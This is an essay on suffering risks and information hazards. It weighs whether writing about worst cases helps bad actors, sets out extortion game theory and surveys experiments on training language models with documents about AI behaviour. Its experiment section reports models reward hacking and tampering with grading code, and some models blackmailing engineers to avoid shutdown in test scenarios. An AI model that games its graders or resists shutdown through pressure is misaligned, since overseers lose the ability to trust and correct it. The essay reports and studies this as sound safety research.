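# Information Hazards and Psychological Costs of Discussing Suffering Risks

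## What suffering risks and information hazards are

A suffering risk, usually shortened to s-risk, is a possible future event or development that would cause suffering on an astronomical scale. Since the early 2010s, a small number of philosophers, researchers and charities have studied s-risks and ways to prevent them. Most have ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Some of them fear that discussing s-risks can itself cause harm, a danger they call an "information hazard", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. This fear led the founder of an internet forum to ban discussion of an idea now called Roko's basilisk in 2010, and led researchers in the field to draw up guidelines in 2019 on how to write about bleak futures.

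### Suffering risks

Writers in the field measure "astronomical" suffering in two ways. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, describes an s-risk as involving severe suffering that vastly exceeds all suffering on Earth so far. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) instead counts suffering that is significant relative to the total expected future suffering that people can influence.

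If the future holds vastly more individuals than the present, the suffering of a tiny minority could exceed all the suffering in history. The Center gives the example of an event that adds 10²⁵ unhappy beings to a future with 10³⁵ happy ones, or one for every ten billion. It classes this as an s-risk but not as a severe existential risk, the older term for events that would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Usage varies, though, and Max Daniel treats every s-risk as an existential risk in his 2017 talk *Why s-risks are the worst existential risks*.

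Estimates of how likely suffering risks are depend on the definition. In *S-risks*, the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours says that some future suffering is very likely, perhaps far more than Earth has known, because there may be many more individuals living many kinds of lives. It guesses that outcomes worse than human extinction are very unlikely, much less likely than extinction itself.

Nothing that has happened so far qualifies as an s-risk. Farms and slaughterhouses killed about 70 billion land animals in 2020 (DiGiovanni, *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*), and people in the field constantly cite factory farming as a precedent. But *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) excludes it because an s-risk would have to exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude.

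An s-risk can come about by accident, with no ill will at all. Suppose a future civilisation wants better forecasts and runs enormous numbers of detailed simulated worlds, and suppose the simulated inhabitants can feel pain. Nobody wants the pain, but removing it would cost accuracy or effort, so it stays. Factory farming works in the same way, with misery as a by-product of cheap meat. (Whether digital minds could suffer is a matter of dispute, and this example depends on it.)

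Suffering risks could also arise from conflict. Two powerful AI systems with opposed goals might fail to compromise, and one might then, as a tactic, bring about something the other considers terrible, even though neither values suffering. Both would end up worse off than if they had settled. DiGiovanni grants that this gives them a reason to avoid the outcome, but adds that the familiar causes of war between rational human actors would apply to them too.

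A straightforward example of a suffering risk from malice is a sadistic ruler who acquires technology that makes his rule permanent and extends his reach far beyond any past dictator's. DiGiovanni cites psychological research in which sadism, psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism tend to occur together. If that holds, people who enjoy cruelty may also be unusually good at gaining power.

Baumann calls s-risks caused by malice or conflict "agential" and accidental ones "incidental". He adds a "natural" class, such as animals starving and falling ill on many planets, which he finds less worrying. Discussing natural s-risks can hardly make them worse, since no agent causes them.

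All of this is conjecture. Baumann describes his scenarios as informed guesses and keeps them short so that no single vivid example crowds out the rest. According to DiGiovanni, the main grounds for doubt are that there is no direct evidence for s-risks and that most intelligent agents want things other than suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk replies that even if many separate scenarios are each improbable, the chance that at least one happens could be fairly high. The arithmetic is sound, but nobody has a good way to find out how improbable each scenario is.

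### The moral views behind the concern

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give special priority to preventing suffering, above all severe suffering. In *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics*, Knutsson and Vinding (2024) include views that look only at consequences, views that add duties and rights to protect people's lives and autonomy, some strands of Buddhist ethics, and views that put suffering first in public policy while leaving people freer in private life.

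Negative utilitarianism is the view in this family that critics discuss most. In its strict form, which Knutsson (2019) examines in *The world destruction argument*, the only moral aim is to minimise suffering, so happiness matters only where it reduces suffering. Weak versions give weight to both but more to suffering. Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, describes two positions in between, one on which happiness matters but can never outweigh any suffering, however slight, and another on which it can outweigh suffering only up to some threshold.

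The idea goes back to remarks by Karl Popper, who, according to Ord, meant it only as a rule of thumb for governments. The philosopher R. N. Smart named the view while attacking it. He pointed out that if the only aim is to minimise suffering, then painlessly ending all life would be right, because nobody would remain to suffer. This is the world destruction argument, and it is the source of the worry that suffering-focused ideas could lead someone to violence. Knutsson and Vinding answer that critics use it against far too many views. It does not apply to someone who puts reducing suffering first but also holds that killing is wrong.

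Worrying about s-risks requires neither of these positions. People who disagree about what makes life good mostly agree that extreme suffering is very bad. DiGiovanni argues from this that someone unsure which moral view is correct has reason to favour an aim that nearly all the candidate views endorse. There is also a practical argument. 80,000 Hours believes that fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on s-risks, so the most useful work may not have been done yet.

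Concern about suffering risks also does not require future pessimism, the belief that the future will probably contain more disvalue than value. The Center on Long-Term Risk recommends suffering-focused ethics, but it accepts in a 2016 paper that if one weighs extreme happiness and extreme suffering equally, expected future happiness exceeds expected future suffering, plausibly by quite a bit. It adds that most of this expected happiness comes from a few unlikely and very good futures.

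People disagree about how high a priority s-risks should be. A classical utilitarian, who gives happiness and suffering the same weight, may think the worst cases so improbable that preventing extinction comes first. Others argue from moral uncertainty that humanity should focus on surviving, so that later generations can think harder about morality than this one has. DiGiovanni replies that in a future containing s-risks, often nobody with recognisably human values is still in charge, so survival alone would not preserve later generations' ability to choose.

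### The organisations

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) housed the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), which published much of the early work on s-risks, including the 2016 paper. In 2020 they became the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a London-based charity that concentrates on s-risks from the development of AI and also makes grants. The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), which publishes work by Baumann, Vinding and Knutsson, focuses more on ethics and on s-risks in general. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studies how to keep very capable AI systems from causing catastrophe. It is relevant here mainly because people in its circle ran LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI where the basilisk affair took place. S-risks have been a minor interest at MIRI, and LessWrong's *Risks of Astronomical Suffering* puts its work on them well behind CLR's.

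The same few people often define s-risks, defend the underlying ethics and warn about the dangers of discussing either, so there is little outside testimony to check their claims against.

### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm, or enables someone to cause it. The paper describes about thirty types, five of which are relevant to s-risks.

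An idea hazard is a general idea that can do harm even without any details. For example, a thief who hears only that a certain make of bicycle lock can be opened without its key has learnt enough to start trying. Bostrom's own example is the idea that fission could be used to make a bomb, which is hazardous because a well-prepared developer can work out the rest.

An attention hazard is a risk created by drawing attention to information that is already public. A newspaper that prints the addresses of houses left empty in August helps burglars, even though anyone could find those houses by walking round town. Bostrom explains that someone who wants to do harm has countless options to consider, and pointing out the most potent ones saves them the search. He therefore rejects the common defence that an idea is already out there. He also warns that clumsy suppression can draw attention to what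 it is meant to hide, and gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a book he considers rather dull, which became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

The commitment hazard is odder because the danger comes from one's own knowledge. Bostrom defines it as the risk that learning something will weaken one's ability to commit credibly to a course of action. For example, a blackmailer has no hold on his target until she opens his letter, but once she has read it, she has to decide whether to pay.

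In an ideological hazard, a true statement causes harm because the person who hears it also holds a false belief. Bostrom imagines Bob, who does whatever a certain scripture commands but does not know that it commands him to drink sea water. Telling him this truth would make him ill. A more ordinary case is a patient who believes that twice the dose works twice as well, and who might take too much after correctly being told that a pill is effective.

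A psychological reaction hazard is the risk that information will sadden or upset the person who receives it, or lower their well-being in some similar way. A mild example is learning the result of a match before watching the recording. Bostrom gives the severe example of a dying mother whose son has just been killed in a distant war, and who will die in peace if the letter telling her arrives late.

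The word "true" in the definition is hard to apply to s-risks, because most scenarios are guesses and some may be impossible. Bob's case suggests a solution. The harmful truth there is about what the scripture commands, even though the command itself is mistaken. Similarly, it can be true that serious researchers consider a scenario possible, and that fact can frighten a reader or interest a malicious one even if the scenario rests on a confusion.

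Bostrom's paper is a catalogue of possible harms from information, though people sometimes cite it as though it showed that talk is dangerous. He says at the outset that he will not try to determine how common or serious these harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of information, and that one would need to know this before drawing conclusions for policy. He allows that thinking about existential risks might do more harm than good, but says that one likes to believe the balance is favourable. He adds that the best response to an information hazard is often to carry on as if it did not exist. Applying one of his labels to a piece of writing therefore identifies a way it could do harm, but showing that it does requires other evidence.

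### Four paths from discussion to harm

People have four fears about discussing s-risks. One is that describing a terrible future might give the idea to someone who wants to bring it about, or draw their attention to it among many other possibilities. These are an idea hazard and an attention hazard, respectively. The description causes this harm only if that person also has, or later acquires, the means.

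Another concerns extortion, which means trying to make a target comply by threatening to bring about something they hate. It works best against someone whose hatreds are known. The 2016 paper from CLR mentions in passing that if one side in a conflict is compassionate and the other is not, the second could threaten to cause suffering as a tactic. On this account, the hazardous information is partly about the speakers, since a group that declares it would give up almost anything to prevent suffering tells potential extorters what to threaten. The target faces the commitment hazard, because a threat works only on someone who knows of it.

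Another hazard is violence. A reader may combine an argument about the importance of suffering with false or half-understood beliefs and conclude that killing would be a kindness. In Bostrom's terms, this is an ideological hazard. The resulting harm is death, possibly on a large scale, which is different from an s-risk. Knutsson makes this distinction in his 2025 paper. He discusses a list of philosophical ideas that the philosopher John Leslie thought might raise the risk of human extinction, including negative utilitarianism, and judges that negative utilitarianism does not look like an important risk factor for astronomical suffering. He adds that even if an idea is a risk factor, it does not follow that anyone should silence it.

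The last is distress, a psychological reaction hazard. The 2016 paper notes that trying to avert such futures means regularly contemplating vast amounts of suffering, which is often demotivating and "may result in depression". It gives this as a reason why so few people take up the subject.

Distress affects the reader, while ideas and violence endanger third parties, who may never have heard of s-risks. People in this field use "infohazard" for both kinds of harm. LessWrong's *Information Hazards* gives two examples, an easy recipe for a dangerous technology and an idea that causes great mental harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, objected in a 2022 post, "Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info".

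He had a point, because the remedies differ. A warning at the top of a page lets anxious readers turn back but doesn't stop malicious ones. Restricting a text to a trusted circle may keep it from malicious readers, but the people in the circle still read it, and they probably read more of this material than anyone else. There is also a moral difference. Knutsson, drawing on the ethics of risk, argues that a risk is easier to justify when the person who bears it has chosen it than when someone else decides and the person exposed has no say. An adult who decides to study s-risks comes closer to choosing the risk than the possible victims of a threat or an attack, who have no say.

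Threats are hard to classify because the reader may receive the threat and have to decide whether to give in, while others would suffer if the extorter carried it out.

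## Whether describing worst cases gives harmful actors ideas

A text about suffering risks can inspire the harm it describes only if a person who wants to do harm, or an AI system that would do harm, comes across it and learns something they did not know and would not have worked out or found elsewhere. They must also have the means to act on it, or get them later, and then act when they otherwise would not have.

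Describing worst cases usually doesn't lead to harm, because readers either learn nothing new or lack the means to act on what they learn. People with a great deal of power have advisers and long experience of coercion, so they learn little from a general account of terrible futures. People who find the idea new rarely have the power to carry it out. At present nobody has the means to cause more suffering than all of history has contained. But a text can stay online for decades, and it is hard to predict who will have such means by then.

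### Individuals, states and armed groups

A cruel or hateful person already intends harm, but a text may give him ideas he would never have had himself, since most violent people are not strategists. These ideas are of little use to him, though, because s-risk scenarios mostly involve civilisations spread across space, AI systems far beyond today's, or rulers whom nobody can remove. He cannot bring any of these about, and he can more easily hurt people near him. The danger grows if he later gains power, like the sadistic ruler in the standard example, or if some technology lets one person cause harm on a vast scale. Even then, the text matters only if it changes how he acts on the cruelty he already had.

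Governments are the actors most able to carry out a worst case, but they have the least to learn from descriptions of one. Many have practised torture, and nuclear-armed states have for decades threatened to kill millions of people in order to deter one another, so their officials already know that a terrible threat can work. Most governments also want something other than suffering, such as obedience or territory, and can usually get it with far less cruelty. There is still an attention hazard, because a planner with a long list of options might take up the one that outside experts call the worst. A careful analysis of when threats succeed could also serve as advice to whoever decides how a government's AI systems should behave in a dispute. Only a small part of the s-risk literature contains such analysis, and that part deserves more caution than the rest.

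Some armed groups, like some states, already use torment to frighten people, and a few might welcome the idea of doing worse. But like individuals, they have no way to cause suffering on the scale of an s-risk.

### The argument that a superintelligence needs no hints

Developers train AI systems on text from the public web, so future systems will very probably take in whatever researchers publish there. *ASI Already Knows About Torture*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, responds to the worry that discussing s-risks from threats might "give an ASI ideas" (an ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is an AI system vastly more intelligent than any human). The author considers this risk improbable and argues that the benefits of open discussion far outweigh it.

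One of the essay's arguments is that conventional threats are cheaper and work better. In its example, someone tells the president of the United States that an enormous number of simulated beings will suffer unless he does as he is told. The president would think the speaker crazy and get back to work. A reader of esoteric philosophy might take the threat seriously, but anyone willing to threaten simulated beings would also be willing to threaten that reader's family, job or reputation.

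This argument is persuasive for human extorters and human targets. It does not cover sadists, who are not trying to persuade anyone and have no use for an easier threat. It also does not cover a conflict between two AI systems, where the target may care a great deal about simulated beings and have no family or career to threaten.

People threatened one another with eternal torment thousands of years ago, and drug cartels, terrorist organisations and authoritarian governments still threaten to torture people or their loved ones. Bostrom's warning about attention hazards barely applies here, because cartels and religions have drawn far more attention to torment than any s-risk paper could.

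The general idea is old, but more specific ones may not be. *Consider keeping your threat models private*, a forum post from early 2025, includes the claim that people who work on s-risks have kept many of their most worrying threat models (accounts of how a particular harm could come about) private. If that is true, outsiders cannot check whether those accounts are as obvious as the threat of hellfire.

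The essay's title comes from the argument that a superintelligence would not need human help to think of threats. The author compares worrying about giving it ideas to a snail worrying about giving humans ideas about slime. It will also have read the whole internet already. I think this is right about a superintelligence, almost by definition.

Earlier, weaker AI systems might never come up with some worst-case scenarios on their own but could repeat them from their training text. A malicious person who asked such a system for suggestions would then get those scenarios too.

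Finally, the author argues that more people working on the problem makes a solution more likely. The author concedes that talking about a problem might make it worse, but thinks that a small, closed circle is unlikely to solve any complex risk, and that progress on s-risks has not been impressive enough for everyone else to rely on a few researchers' judgement. A handful of recruits would indeed be a large gain in so small a field. But researchers can recruit people with a general description of the problem and share the most detailed scenarios with them afterwards.

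A commenter on the essay replied that its arguments had merit but were not new and had plausible counterarguments, and recommended roughly the current level of caution. The commenter also objected that the author had acted unilaterally, and noted that public debate on such questions may lean towards openness because the people who worry most will not give their examples in public. The author answered that private conversations had turned up no argument that changed their mind. Neither cites a case in which a text about s-risks gave anyone a harmful idea. This is only weak evidence that such texts are safe, since nobody yet has the means to act on such an idea.

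### Experiments on text about misbehaving AI

A text could also make an AI system behave worse without teaching it anything it could not have worked out. During pretraining, a language model learns by predicting enormous amounts of text. Some of that text describes misaligned AI systems, which act against their developers' intentions. If much of it shows AI systems lying and seizing power, a model playing the part of an AI assistant may behave the same way. *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025) called for experiments on this possibility. TurnTrout is the forum name of Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind.

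In the discussion, the commenter Raemon guessed that the effect would matter mainly for the first barely superintelligent systems, because later ones would rediscover deception for themselves. TurnTrout disagreed, replying that a model may well find out that deception exists, but training it on the statement that AI systems deceive might make it more likely to deceive. He compared this to training a model on more mathematics than code, which makes it more mathematical without hiding code from it. On this account the text need not be true to cause harm, so the danger falls outside Bostrom's definition of an information hazard, and a novel could do as much damage as a research paper.

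In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues studied reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. With a model's help, they wrote a large set of documents claiming that Anthropic's model Claude often does this, and another set claiming that it never does. The documents discussed the behaviour without demonstrating it. In the largest model, training on the first set raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and training on the second lowered it to 3.5%. One of the other models showed no increase, and the team could not explain why. Realistic post-training, the later stage in which developers shape a model's conduct, removed almost all of the worst effects, such as tampering with the code that graded the model's work, but some milder effects remained. The team describes these results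 as preliminary.

The volume of text matters when deciding whether to publish. Hu and colleagues used about 150 million tokens (a token averages about three-quarters of a word), and most of the change came within the first 59 million, equivalent to some 2,200 papers of 20,000 words each, all describing one behaviour. *Consider keeping your threat models private* cites this volume as a reason for calm, along with the success of post-training and of the flattering documents. Its author concludes that most discussion can stay public, but would keep a threat model private if it is new, highly non-obvious or especially horrific. Many unpublished s-risk scenarios would presumably meet all three conditions.

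Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, went further and trained models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is small by current standards. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI, including stories about evil machines, filtered out. Two more learned from ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well. The team then gave each model thousands of imagined situations, each with a choice of two actions, one of them misaligned.

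| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents on badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The filtered model's results suggest that existing writing about AI has some effect, but the extra documents on badly behaved AI had a much smaller one. They raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51% on questions that resembled them, and not at all on the others. Both figures are close to the 50% expected from random guessing. After post-training, the model trained on these documents did better than the one trained on ordinary text. But when the team added the documents only near the end of training, the effect was larger, and in some of these runs the harm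 outlasted post-training. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Alignment Pretraining* guessed that much of the effect came from the similarity between the test questions and the documents. That fits the result for bad behaviour better than the result for good behaviour, which carried over to questions that didn't resemble the documents.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, weakened the case further with a larger test. Researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, and trained copies on 230,000 of the same documents, either the good or the bad ones. A third copy got neither. All three then received reasoning training, but no safety training that might have masked a difference. On multiple-choice questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the copies differed in the expected order, though by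 less. In realistic conversations, both copies trained on the documents behaved at least as well as the third, and on one test the copy trained on bad examples did best. On tasks where the copies acted with some independence, their average scores did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that reading about failures of either kind may make the subject more salient, so that later training works better, but they say they have no good explanation.

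Anthropic has reported something closer to a real case, in which some of its models blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this largely to gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations and had not prepared the models to act on their own. They think that in unfamiliar situations the models fell back on expectations from pretraining, most likely from science fiction. Misbehaviour was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Claude's intended values, together with stories about admirable AI systems, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

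Press coverage simplified this, as in Leistner's (2026) headline, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*. The experiment shows that good stories lower the rate, but not that bad stories raised it, because nobody removed the bad stories. Turner himself, in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, called self-fulfilling misalignment still "pretty hypothetical".

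These experiments tested behaviours such as deception, blackmail and cheating, which are already common in writing about AI. None used texts about s-risks. *Consider keeping your threat models private* proposes s-risk behaviours as a good subject for a careful experiment because models have probably seen little about them. The effect might be larger, since each new text would make up a bigger share of what the model has learned about the subject, or it might be too small to measure.

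Even a real effect would not show that people should write less. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, urged TurnTrout to say that the intervention should be in AI systems, not in human discussion. TurnTrout added a note saying so, and said that self-censorship would hardly matter among trillions of other tokens. Developers can filter their training text or add better examples. Website owners can ask automated collectors to stay away or show sensitive posts only to readers who log in, though neither measure is reliable. These remedies leave people free to discuss the subject, but they do nothing about readers who mean harm.

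### When publishing is worth it

Publishing is worth it when the added chance of harm multiplied by the size of that harm is smaller than the added chance of prevention multiplied by its benefit. *ASI Already Knows About Torture* ends by claiming that the expected value favours openness, but gives no numbers. Suppose a researcher has written two papers, a general survey of s-risks and a detailed account of one scenario that nobody has published. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

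| | General survey | Unpublished scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with harmful intent reads it | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| They learn something they would not otherwise have learned | 1 in 100 | 1 in 5 |
| They have or gain the means | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| They act on it | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| **Added chance of harm** | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 5 million |
| **Added chance of prevention** | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |

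If the catastrophe a paper might cause is about as bad as the one it might prevent, the decision to publish depends only on which is more likely. Astronomical stakes don't favor either choice, because they are present on both sides. With these numbers, the survey is ten times as likely to prevent a disaster as to cause one, so the researcher should publish it. The unpublished scenario is twice as likely to cause a disaster as to prevent one.

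Only one estimate differs between the two papers, the chance that a harmful reader learns something new, and publishing stops being worthwhile once that chance passes 1 in 10. The chance that such a reader gains the means to cause harm is much harder to guess, and if it were above 1 in 1,000, publishing even the survey would be a mistake. But if malicious people could easily gain such means, there would also be more disasters to prevent, so the harms and benefits of publishing would tend to rise together. A higher chance that the reader learns something new doesn't raise the benefits in this way, and an author can investigate that chance by searching the literature or asking a few people who know it.

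Suppose a researcher thinks a paper's content is equally likely to be familiar or new. Publishing at once is then slightly worse than not publishing, because the average added chance of harm is 1.05 in 10 million and the chance of preventing harm is 1 in 10 million. Finding out first, and publishing only if the content is familiar, gives a net gain of about 1 in 22 million. This delays publication, but the researcher can end the delay at any time, whereas nobody can reliably withdraw a paper once others have copied it.

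## Whether visible concern about suffering invites extortion

The worry about extortion is that people who speak openly about s-risks reveal what to threaten them with, which could attract threats that nobody would otherwise make. If a target refuses to comply, the threat could be carried out and cause real suffering.

Researchers in the field take threats of this kind seriously. In its plans for 2020, the Effective Altruism Foundation quoted from its research agenda on conflict between AI systems. The agenda's preface expresses the belief that threats against altruistic values, made by powerful AI agents or by humans with AI assistance, "may be among the largest sources of expected suffering". It mentions the Cold War as a case where strategic threats endangered civilisation. Expected suffering is the probability of an event multiplied by the suffering it would cause, so the claim could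 be true even if such threats are very unlikely. The foundation gave no estimate of either number. The claim is also about powerful parties in the future, and it could be true even if nothing written today makes their threats more likely.

### When a threat pays

Suppose an extorter demands something worth G to him. Carrying out his threat would cost him C, in money, effort or retaliation, and p is the chance that the target gives in. If she gives in, he gains G and doesn't have to do anything. If she refuses, he carries out the threat and loses C. On average, making the threat brings him

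pG − (1 − p)C

This is positive when pG exceeds (1 − p)C, or in other words when p is greater than C/(G + C).

If G is 100 and C is 20, the threshold is 20/120, or 1/6. At p = 0.1 his expected gain from the threat is 10 − 18 = −8, so he leaves the target alone. At p = 0.3 it is 30 − 14 = +16. An essay that raises his estimate of p from 0.1 to 0.3 therefore gives him a reason to make the threat, and he will carry it out seven times in ten.

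But he could also threaten her job or her reputation. Suppose this would cost him the same, and she would give in half the time. That threat is worth 50 − 10 = +40 to him. He will choose it whether the suffering threat is worth −8 or +16, so the essay doesn't change his choice. With these costs, publicity affects his choice only if it convinces him that a threat to cause suffering would work more than half the time. If *ASI Already Knows About Torture* is right that conventional threats are cheaper and work on more people, nearly all human extorters have a conventional threat that is worth more to them.

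C, what the extorter loses by carrying out the threat, matters as much as p. If C were only 1, the threshold would drop to 1/101, or about 1%. The main reason to worry more about the future than the present is that advanced technology might let someone cause suffering on a large scale with few resources. But then an extorter would hardly need to read anything, because he could assume that almost anyone with ordinary decency would give in at least 1% of the time.

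In this model, suffering comes from threats that fail, so expected suffering is highest when the target gives in just often enough to make threats worthwhile. If she gives in less than one time in six, the extorter makes no threat. If she gives in slightly more often than that, he makes the threat and has to carry it out about five times in six. A target who gives in nine times in ten rarely sees a threat carried out, but she keeps losing what he demands, and he can use it to threaten others.

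### Credibility, targets and willingness to concede

In the model, the extorter always does what he said he would do. But once the target has refused, carrying out the threat lowers his payoff by 20, so he would do better to walk away unless he has a reputation to protect or has somehow bound himself in advance. A target who understands this will doubt him. She has even more reason to doubt a threat of astronomical suffering, because nobody today has the means to cause it. Bluffing still takes little effort, so extorters may try it even on people who would hardly ever give in. A bluff can frighten its target or make her lose money, but it doesn't create the suffering it describes.

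Credibility may become easier to establish. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni suggests that powerful AI systems could make credible commitments, for instance by giving a task to a subagent bound to instructions that others can audit. This would help them keep promises as well as carry out threats.

An extorter also needs a target who has what he wants. People who write about s-risks are easy to find, but they control little money. The Effective Altruism Foundation budgeted $994,000 for 2020, with about seven full-time staff. A criminal who wanted money could find thousands of richer businesses, and he could threaten most of their owners without relying on moral arguments. Influence could be worth more to an extorter than money. If people from this small field came to advise an AI developer on what its systems should value,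 for example, an extorter might care a good deal about which threats would sway them.

Extortion is also harder when the people who share a concern each control few resources. Suppose a thousand people all hate the idea of vast suffering, and each could give the extorter 0.1, for a total of 100. He has to persuade almost all of them. Each can reason that her own 0.1 is unlikely to decide whether he is satisfied, and may hope that the others will contribute. A single party with the same values who controls all 100 can meet his demand alone. Powerful governments or AI systems with compassionate values are therefore much better targets than a scattered readership, and the foundation's claim is about threats involving such powerful parties.

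An extorter probably would not learn much about such a target from old essays, because he could watch what it does. Baumann's 2017 blog post *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* raises the possibility that one party might eventually run faithful simulations of another to check what it actually values. If that becomes possible, today's writing would add little to what the extorter knows about powerful AI systems, but it could still matter by influencing what values people give them.

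Then there is the gap between caring and conceding. Public concern tells an extorter how much a threat would hurt, whereas p is the chance that the target gives in, and the two can come apart. A parent may love her child and still refuse to pay a kidnapper because she expects him to come back for more. Someone whose main aim is to reduce suffering has a similar reason to refuse, since paying rewards the extorter and may lead to more threats. She might pay anyway if she thinks a single refusal would be catastrophic. A public statement that one would give up anything to prevent suffering is therefore far more useful to an extorter than a statement that suffering is very bad, which nearly everyone already believes. The exception is concern about beings that most people ignore, such as simulated minds, because there a public statement does set the speaker apart. (Threats that people attribute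 to agents who do not exist yet, as in the case of Roko's basilisk, involve further problems.)

### Refusing to give in

If the extorter knows that p is zero, his threat is worth −20 to him and he has no reason to make it. A policy of refusal is therefore the simplest defence, and some governments claim to follow one when terrorists take hostages. According to The Times of Israel, the United States adopted its policy after the Palestinian group Black September kidnapped and murdered two American diplomats in Sudan in March 1973. HSToday reports that the captors killed them and a Belgian hostage shortly after the broadcast of remarks by the president. Refusal protects possible future victims but puts the people the extorter already holds at greater risk.

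Boston University's *POV*, a 2014 opinion piece in favour of refusing to pay, contrasts the United States and Britain with France and Spain, which have implicitly acknowledged helping to arrange payments. Researchers can use this variation to compare the two approaches.

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, divided countries into three groups by how often they made concessions, and used a statistical model that allows the rate of kidnappings to shift at certain points in time. Between 2001 and 2013, successful negotiations by terrorists encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. From 1978 to 2013, the figure was 26% to 57%. The threat model predicts this increase if kidnappers raise their estimate of p when they see that somebody has paid.

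Not everyone accepts that refusal deters. In 2014, two years before that paper, Brian Jenkins, a terrorism expert at the RAND Corporation, called the evidence for the deterrent effect "meager and unconvincing", as The Times of Israel reported. He thought destroying the groups responsible was the most effective way to reduce kidnappings, though he also saw sound reasons for governments to refuse. The historical record is hard to interpret. Kidnappings in Latin America fell as governments destroyed the groups behind them, often through brutal repression, and embassy takeovers fell as embassies were fortified. HSToday notes that both declines strengthened the belief that refusing concessions had worked. *Four Myths About Ransoms* (2015) disputes the assumption that refusing makes a country's citizens less attractive targets.

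The kidnapping research supports the part of the s-risk worry that says concessions invite further threats, but it does not test whether visible concern does. Governments that pay ransoms and governments that refuse all profess to care about their citizens, and Brandt and colleagues compared them by how often they conceded, not by how much concern they expressed. If anything, this suggests that an extorter should consider a target's record of paying before its moral views.

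The kidnapping figures may also not apply here. Kidnappers deal with the same governments repeatedly, so governments have time to develop a reputation for paying or refusing, whereas a threat of astronomical suffering might come only once. Kidnappers can also gain publicity when nobody pays, which makes refusal less effective against them than against an extorter who wants only the concession. And a kidnapper already holds his hostage, so nobody doubts that he can carry out his threat.

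The target of a threat has to convince the extorter that she will refuse, but a compassionate target will be tempted to give in once the threat is real. This weakness matters more as the stakes rise. Governments have tried to remove the temptation by restricting families and insurers. *Four Myths About Ransoms* mentions reports that an American official told the family of journalist James Foley that they would face prosecution if they paid a ransom, and that the British home secretary had banned insurers from reimbursing payments to terrorists.

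The extorter can commit himself too. In an example from DiGiovanni, two AI systems each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource before either can see that the other has done the same. Neither can back down, so they end up in a conflict that neither wanted. Conditional commitments might not solve this. If one system promises to lower its demand when it meets an incompatible one, the other has a reason to demand a lot. Baumann also raises the concern that a policy which makes extortion less profitable gives extorters a motive to punish the target for adopting it, and the punishment would fall on whatever she originally cared about.

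### Staying out of reach

The economist Thomas Schelling, whose book *The Strategy of Conflict* appeared in 1960, observed that a threat works only if it reaches its target. Someone who can't receive a threat can't comply with it, so an extorter who knows this has no reason to send it. A blackmailer gains nothing by writing to a woman he knows never opens her letters, which is the reverse of Bostrom's commitment hazard.

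Being unreachable deters an extorter only if he knows about it. Otherwise he may send the threat, take the silence for refusal and carry it out. An organisation that publishes research, raises money and answers email would find it hard to convince anyone that it is unreachable, and becoming unreachable would also cut it off from honest offers. An extorter can also go through a colleague or make his demand in public.

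A milder version is to hide one's values, so that an extorter doesn't know what to threaten. Baumann mentions misrepresenting one's values as a possible strategy against threats but does not pursue it. The strategy would be awkward for people whose work is persuading others to care about suffering.

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is a harmless substitute that an agent adopts so that threats target it instead of what the agent cares about. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Baumann named it in a 2017 post.

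In Baumann's example, Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, and Bob might threaten to kill her unless she pays. She changes her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing the creation of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm in diameter. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere. If she treats this threat exactly as she would have treated the death threat, Bob's expected payoff doesn't change. With the numbers above and p = 0.3, he still expects +16, and Alice still gives in three times in ten. In the other seven cases, she ends up with a sphere she didn't want, but she is still alive.

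The scheme removes the worst outcome but does not protect Alice's money. It also requires an agent that can change its goals. Humans mostly cannot, so Baumann has AI systems in mind, though he wonders whether people's strong reactions to the burning of flags or holy books work somewhat like a surrogate goal. The sphere must be something that rarely occurs naturally, or Alice will waste effort preventing it when nobody is threatening her. Ideally, she would care about spheres only when somebody makes them as part of a threat, but then she would need a reliable way to tell a threat from an ordinary offer of trade, which Baumann considers difficult.

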